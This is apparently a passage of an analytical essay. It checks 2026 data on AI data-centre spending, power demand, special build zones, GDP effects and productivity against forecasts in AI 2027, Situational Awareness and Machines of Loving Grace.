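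Other delays would remain. In an interview with Lawfare, the energy researcher Arnab Datta grouped the barriers to powering data centres as economic, legal, political and environmental. He began with the economic ones because gigawatt-scale energy projects are so expensive and risky. This makes it hard to agree with Aschenbrenner that the barriers are "entirely self-made". Changing the law wouldn't remove the cost of building a power station, although cheap robot labour might eventually lower it.

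Some companies have also generated their own power to build faster. xAI powered its Colossus data centre in Memphis, which *AI 2027* uses as its modern precedent for speed, partly with its own gas turbines. It ran them for months before the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. Part of the project's speed came from building first and getting permission later, which Amodei says an aligned AI would not want to do if it meant breaking the law.

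The legal alternative is to create special zones. The American think tank IFP has proposed "special compute zones" for data centres, pointing to competition from the Gulf states and to a $140 billion commitment to AI by the state-owned Bank of China. Anthropic, Amodei's company, has a similar plan. It recommends leasing military and Energy Department land to data-centre builders, partly to avoid state and local zoning. The government could also force utilities to connect projects that are critical for national security. Amodei may want AI to respect human constraints, but his company wants the federal government to help builders avoid some of them, including local control over land use.

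Governments have begun to set up such places. In April 2025 the US Energy Department listed 16 of its sites as possible homes for AI data centres, and in July it chose four, hoping to have some data centres running by the end of 2027. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. These projects are for computing, so they are weak evidence of how a government would treat robot factories. But they show that officials will make exceptions for AI long before superintelligence, though the projects are scheduled to take one to three years.

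The zones in *AI 2027* go from announcement to working factories in about three months. Tesla's factory in Shanghai is probably the best real comparison, since local officials were eager to help. The 168 days that Binder cites cover only construction. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, broke ground in January 2019 and delivered its first cars to employees at the end of that year, nearly 18 months after signing. To match the story, superintelligence would have to make the whole process six times as fast, including the months before construction. Alexander suggests avoiding some of this wait by drawing small zones around existing car plants in cities like Detroit. These sites already have buildings and power lines, but people also live nearby.

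## What data centres, electricity and GDP show so far

Data centres are the only part of the forecast build-up that companies have begun on a large scale. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both give figures for 2026, which can now be compared with what has happened. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives none for data centres or electricity. GDP is harder to use as a test, partly because none of the three texts forecasts unusual growth for 2026 and partly because it measures some of the expected benefits of AI badly.

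### The forecasts for 2026

*AI 2027* puts global AI capital at $1 trillion in 2026, defined as the cost of owning all the AI computing power in use. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by co-author Dean (2025), separately estimates $600 billion of spending on AI data centres during that year. Multiplying the chips Dean expected in each year from 2023 to 2026 by their cost gives about $1.1 trillion, so the $1 trillion is a running total rather than one year's spending.

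The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital in 2025 and were likely to spend 75% more in 2026, for a two-year total of over $1.1 trillion. Some of that paid for things other than AI, but the total also leaves out smaller companies and everything bought before 2025, so the forecast looks about right.

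AI Futures Project probably underestimated how much power AI data centres would need. It expected them to need 38 gigawatts (GW) worldwide at full load in 2026, and Dean's supplement gives 29 GW. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would already take about 30 GW, including cooling and other equipment, though companies had probably not installed all of those chips. But *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year, which would bring the total to about 60 GW by the end of 2026.

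Most of the error came from the equipment around the chips. Dean expected companies to own the equivalent of 18 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million. Dean allowed 750 watts for each H100's worth of computing, while Epoch AI's figures imply up to 2,000 watts.

*AI 2027* also has AI using 33 GW in the United States, or 2.5% of the country's generating capacity. Nobody measures this directly, but the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Three-quarters of 30 GW would be 1.7% of American capacity at the end of 2025, and another doubling would make it 3.4% a year later. Data centres that drew 33 GW continuously would use nearly 7% of the country's electricity, much more than their 2.5% share of capacity, because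 American power stations produce on average only a little over a third of what they could.

In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner expected AI worldwide to use about 5% as much electricity in 2026 as the United States produces. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm Gartner forecast that data centres would use 565 terawatt-hours that year, with AI servers using 31% of it. The AI servers' use would equal about 4% of American production, or 6% if their share of the cooling is included. Such estimates are rough. Our World in Data compares two figures for all data centres in 2025, 485 and 788 terawatt-hours, and the higher one includes cryptocurrency mining.

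Aschenbrenner put worldwide AI investment at about $500 billion in 2026. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, finds that Americans alone were investing about $840 billion a year in data centres, computers and communications equipment, though not all of that is for AI. A better estimate of what the boom added is the spending above the 2015–2022 trend, which was 1.3% of GDP, or about $440 billion. With the rest of the world included, Aschenbrenner's figure was probably about right or somewhat low.

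*Situational Awareness*'s best-known forecast is that the power of the largest training cluster, the group of chips that trains a single model, will continue to grow tenfold every two years, from about 1 GW in 2026 to 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November, with 1.04 GW of computing equipment, or about 1.2 GW with Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI estimates the site's cost at $35 billion, which fits the forecast of "$10s of billions". The largest single training run may use less power than the whole site, which can do many jobs at once.

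| Forecast for 2026 | Predicted | Best available estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: cost of all AI computing in use | $1 trillion | Over $1.1 trillion of capital spending by the largest technology companies in 2025–26, not all for AI | About right |
| *AI 2027*: AI power worldwide, at full load | 38 GW | 30 GW at the end of 2025, roughly doubling each year | Probably too low |
| *AI 2027*: AI's share of US generating capacity | 2.5% | 1.7% at the end of 2025, perhaps 3.4% a year later | About right |
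| *Situational Awareness*: power of the largest cluster | About 1 GW | About 1.2 GW for the largest site | About right |
| *Situational Awareness*: cost of the largest cluster | Tens of billions of dollars | $35 billion | Right |
| *Situational Awareness*: AI investment worldwide in the year | About $500 billion | $440–840 billion in the United States alone | About right or too low |
| *Situational Awareness*: AI electricity use worldwide, compared with US production | 5% | 4–6% | About right |
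| *Machines of Loving Grace* | No figures | | |

This is a good record for forecasts made in 2024 and early 2025, when most people would have thought the numbers far too high. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's review of how Aschenbrenner's predictions had fared by May 2026, also finds that most of his technology and infrastructure predictions were on track. His political predictions did much worse. For example, the American government had not merged the AI companies into a national project, and Congress had not approved trillions of dollars for one.

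### Where the trends part in 2028 and 2030

Aschenbrenner's figures for later years depend on growth keeping pace with his trend, but in some respects it has already been slower. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while his trend requires a doubling about every seven months. The difference is small over a year but grows very large by 2030.

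| Forecast | Aschenbrenner | Other projections |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster, 2028 | 10 GW | About 5 GW if the ten-month doubling continues |
| Largest cluster, 2030 | 100 GW, over $1 trillion | About 28 GW if the ten-month doubling continues; 9 GW and $200 billion in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Electricity, 2030 | AI alone uses as much as the US now produces, about 4,250 terawatt-hours | All the world's data centres use 950 terawatt-hours (IEA) |

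Construction under way suggests that even 5 GW is too high for 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expects to be finished that year, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 GW of computing equipment. Companies could reach 10 GW by linking several sites with fibre-optic cable, as Ostrovsky suggests, and this might work just as well as a single site. Aschenbrenner himself thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI.

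Projected demand from all American AI data centres is closer to Aschenbrenner's expectations. Ostrovsky finds that they could need 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue, while all of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. If the data centres ran constantly on newly generated power, they would raise American electricity production by about a fifth. That would match Aschenbrenner's forecast of growth by "10s of percent", although he expected a single cluster to need 100 GW.

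The IEA is more cautious because of shortages. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and turbines are so scarce that the IEA doubts a data centre can always start sooner by generating its own power. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* puts the wait for the largest turbines at up to six years. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, is also scarce, and the IEA expects that shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

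These shortages count against Aschenbrenner's claim that the barriers to American data centres are "entirely self-made". He thought builders could finish an efficient gas plant in about two years and that producing enough turbines would be hard but feasible. Repealing environmental rules doesn't produce more turbines, and manufacturers can build more turbine factories only if they expect demand to last long enough to pay for them.

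Better management can sometimes replace new equipment, though. Power grids have spare capacity except during peak demand. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down during those peaks, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%. An AI that scheduled its own work around the peaks would make that easier, although nobody has yet done it on this scale.

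### Why data centres say little about robot factories

Companies build data centres with existing supply chains, although the industry's fast growth resembles the start of an industrial explosion. They order chips from Taiwan, turbines from established manufacturers and concrete from the nearest plant, and they hire people to put everything together. A finished data centre produces no chips, turbines or concrete, whereas the robot economy in *AI 2027* has to make all of them as well as the robots.

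Furman finds that American private investment apart from computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year, after adjusting for building costs. Data centres probably caused only part of these declines, but an industrial explosion would have the opposite effect, making factories the fastest-growing part of construction.

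Prices also suggest that one industry is competing for a limited supply of inputs. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that data centres have raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to increase overall inflation. If machines were already making more machines cheaply, these prices should eventually fall.

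The size of the boom isn't strong evidence either. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that data centres could require annual investment of 3.6% of American GDP through 2032. Ten years at that rate would total 36% of a year's GDP. Aschenbrenner notes that British railway companies invested about 40% of a year's GDP between 1841 and 1850. The railways transformed Britain, but its economy still grew by only a few percent a year.

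The data-centre record supports one assumption that all three texts rely on, that investors will pay for very large projects before the returns are certain. It also shows that a physical industry can double the size of its largest projects in under a year while it is still small enough to buy what it needs from other industries.

### How $840 billion became 0.3% of GDP

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%. Furman estimates that the data-centre boom had raised the level of GDP by only about 0.3% in total, which suggests that AI did not cause most of the growth.

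Imports explain most of the difference. If a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $75 on foreign equipment, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $75 of imports, so GDP rises by $25. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports, which leaves a quarter of 1.3% of GDP, or about 0.3%.

He reached the figure with the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, which also allows for higher interest rates. When data centres compete for workers and money, the central bank keeps rates higher to control inflation, and people build fewer homes. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. The stock market had a larger effect than one might expect from imports, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Together, data centres and rising share prices raised GDP by about 0.6%.

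A much higher figure circulated in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. He cautioned that the economy would probably still have grown without AI, since lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries. The 92% is the share of recorded growth that came from this investment, whereas the 0.3% is an estimate of how much smaller the economy would have been without the boom. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), who examine how the American accounts record AI, likewise find that the boom did far more for demand in 2025 than for GDP growth.

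If data-centre spending stays at the level it was due to reach at the end of 2026, Furman expects GDP to be about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 than otherwise. If spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year, the gain would be about 0.7%. These figures cover only the effect of building and equipping data centres. They leave out what AI does once it is running, which is what the three texts are mainly about.

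### Productivity so far

Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, agree that the effect on the whole economy has been small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute most of the improvement to causes that predate generative AI. They also find that adoption is growing quickly, but most companies use AI very little or not at all. They still expect large and lasting effects later.

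This fits Amodei's view that companies take time to adopt a new technology. Suppose AI makes 5% of workers 20% more productive. Total output rises by about 1%, which over three years adds only a third of a percentage point to annual growth. Productivity growth ordinarily varies by more than that, so the effect would be hard to see. But the statistics would look much the same if AI were useful in only a few jobs, so they can't yet show that a much larger gain is coming.

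None of this is strong evidence for or against *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness*, because both describe a fairly normal economy until AI has automated its own research. Poor productivity figures in 2026 would count against them only if the figures showed that AI was failing at tasks it needs for that research. AI does not appear to be failing at those tasks, since its share of the work inside AI companies has been rising much faster than its use elsewhere.

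### Why GDP could stay low after AI becomes powerful

Real GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in every product, weighted by how much people spend on each. A product can therefore become far more plentiful without raising GDP much. Suppose people spend 1% of their income on some service, and AI cuts its price by 90% while they use ten times as much. Spending on the service stays at 1% of income, so the tenfold increase adds only about 2.3% to GDP. If the service becomes free, its weight drops to zero and further improvements add nothing.

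The same weighting can slow growth in an economy that is automating quickly. If half of spending goes on products whose output grows by 30% a year, and the other half on things like childcare and live music, whose output grows by 1%, total growth is 15.5%. As the automated products get cheaper, people may spend less of their income on them. If their share of spending falls to 10%, total growth falls to 3.9%, even though the output of the automated industries is still growing by 30% a year.

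Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In the classic case, machines made American farms far more productive, and farming now accounts for only about 1% of the country's GDP. The effect weakens if people keep finding new uses for cheap manufactured goods, or if the owners of robot factories spend most of their income on more factories. The owners in *AI 2027* do spend it that way, so GDP would be a better guide to that scenario than to one in which AI mainly serves consumers.

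GDP would understate progress most in medicine. Suppose a single $5,000 treatment cures a disease that used to cost $20,000 a year to manage. Spending on the disease collapses, and the nurses and money go to other uses. GDP rises if the patient returns to work, but it doesn't include the patient's relief. If the patient instead lives another 20 years in retirement, GDP per person might fall, since the population would be larger by one person with hardly any more output.

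GDP does not count the value of longer lives. In *The Health of Nations*, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that the twentieth century's gains in life expectancy were worth about as much to Americans as all the growth in their consumption of other goods and services. If Amodei is right about medicine, his compressed century could therefore bring enormous benefits without GDP growth ever reaching 20%.

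### A century of growth in ten years

An economy that grows by 2% a year for a century becomes about 7.2 times as large (1.02^100 ≈ 7.24). To grow that much in ten years, it would have to expand by about 22% a year, because 7.24^(1/10) ≈ 1.22. Amodei's compressed century is a range, so the corresponding growth rates vary widely:

| Normal progress | Squeezed into | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 10 years | 10% |
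| 50 years | 5 years | 22% |
| 100 years | 10 years | 22% |
| 100 years | 5 years | 49% |

*Machines of Loving Grace* applies this compression to biology and medicine but does not extend it to economic output. Health care makes up about 18% of American GDP, so if its output grew by 22% a year while everything else grew by 2%, the whole economy would grow by roughly 5.6%. This estimate is probably too high, because statisticians measure health care mostly by the treatments people receive and only partly by how well those treatments work.

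The table is more useful for judging Amodei's 2026 forecast of 10–20% growth. Ten years at that pace would produce as much growth as roughly 50 to 90 normal years, which would require new factories, homes and power stations as well as new medicines.

### What economists' models predict

Forecasts differ by more than a factor of a hundred, largely because economists assume that AI will do different things. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), among the most cautious, estimates that within ten years companies will profitably use AI for tasks worth 4.6% of the economy, cutting the cost of those tasks by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

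Acemoglu's method is sound for small changes, but the result depends on what AI can do, and AI has improved a lot since he chose his numbers. If companies used AI for 40% of tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give a productivity gain of 20% over ten years, or about 1.8% a year. That would be one of the largest productivity booms on record, but far below Amodei's range. Faster growth would require something Acemoglu's calculation leaves out, such as AI that speeds up research or robots that build more robots.

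Models that include those effects can produce much faster growth, such as the 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario. Jones and Tonetti's model produces a far smaller acceleration because weak links limit growth.

The IEA estimates from economic modelling that AI-driven growth would raise energy demand in 2035 by only 1–4%, because it assumes that AI will mostly help knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, and these services use little energy per dollar of output. A robot economy would need its energy supply to grow almost as fast as its output, unless it became much more efficient. Electricity production, minus what data centres use, could therefore reveal an industrial explosion sooner than GDP.
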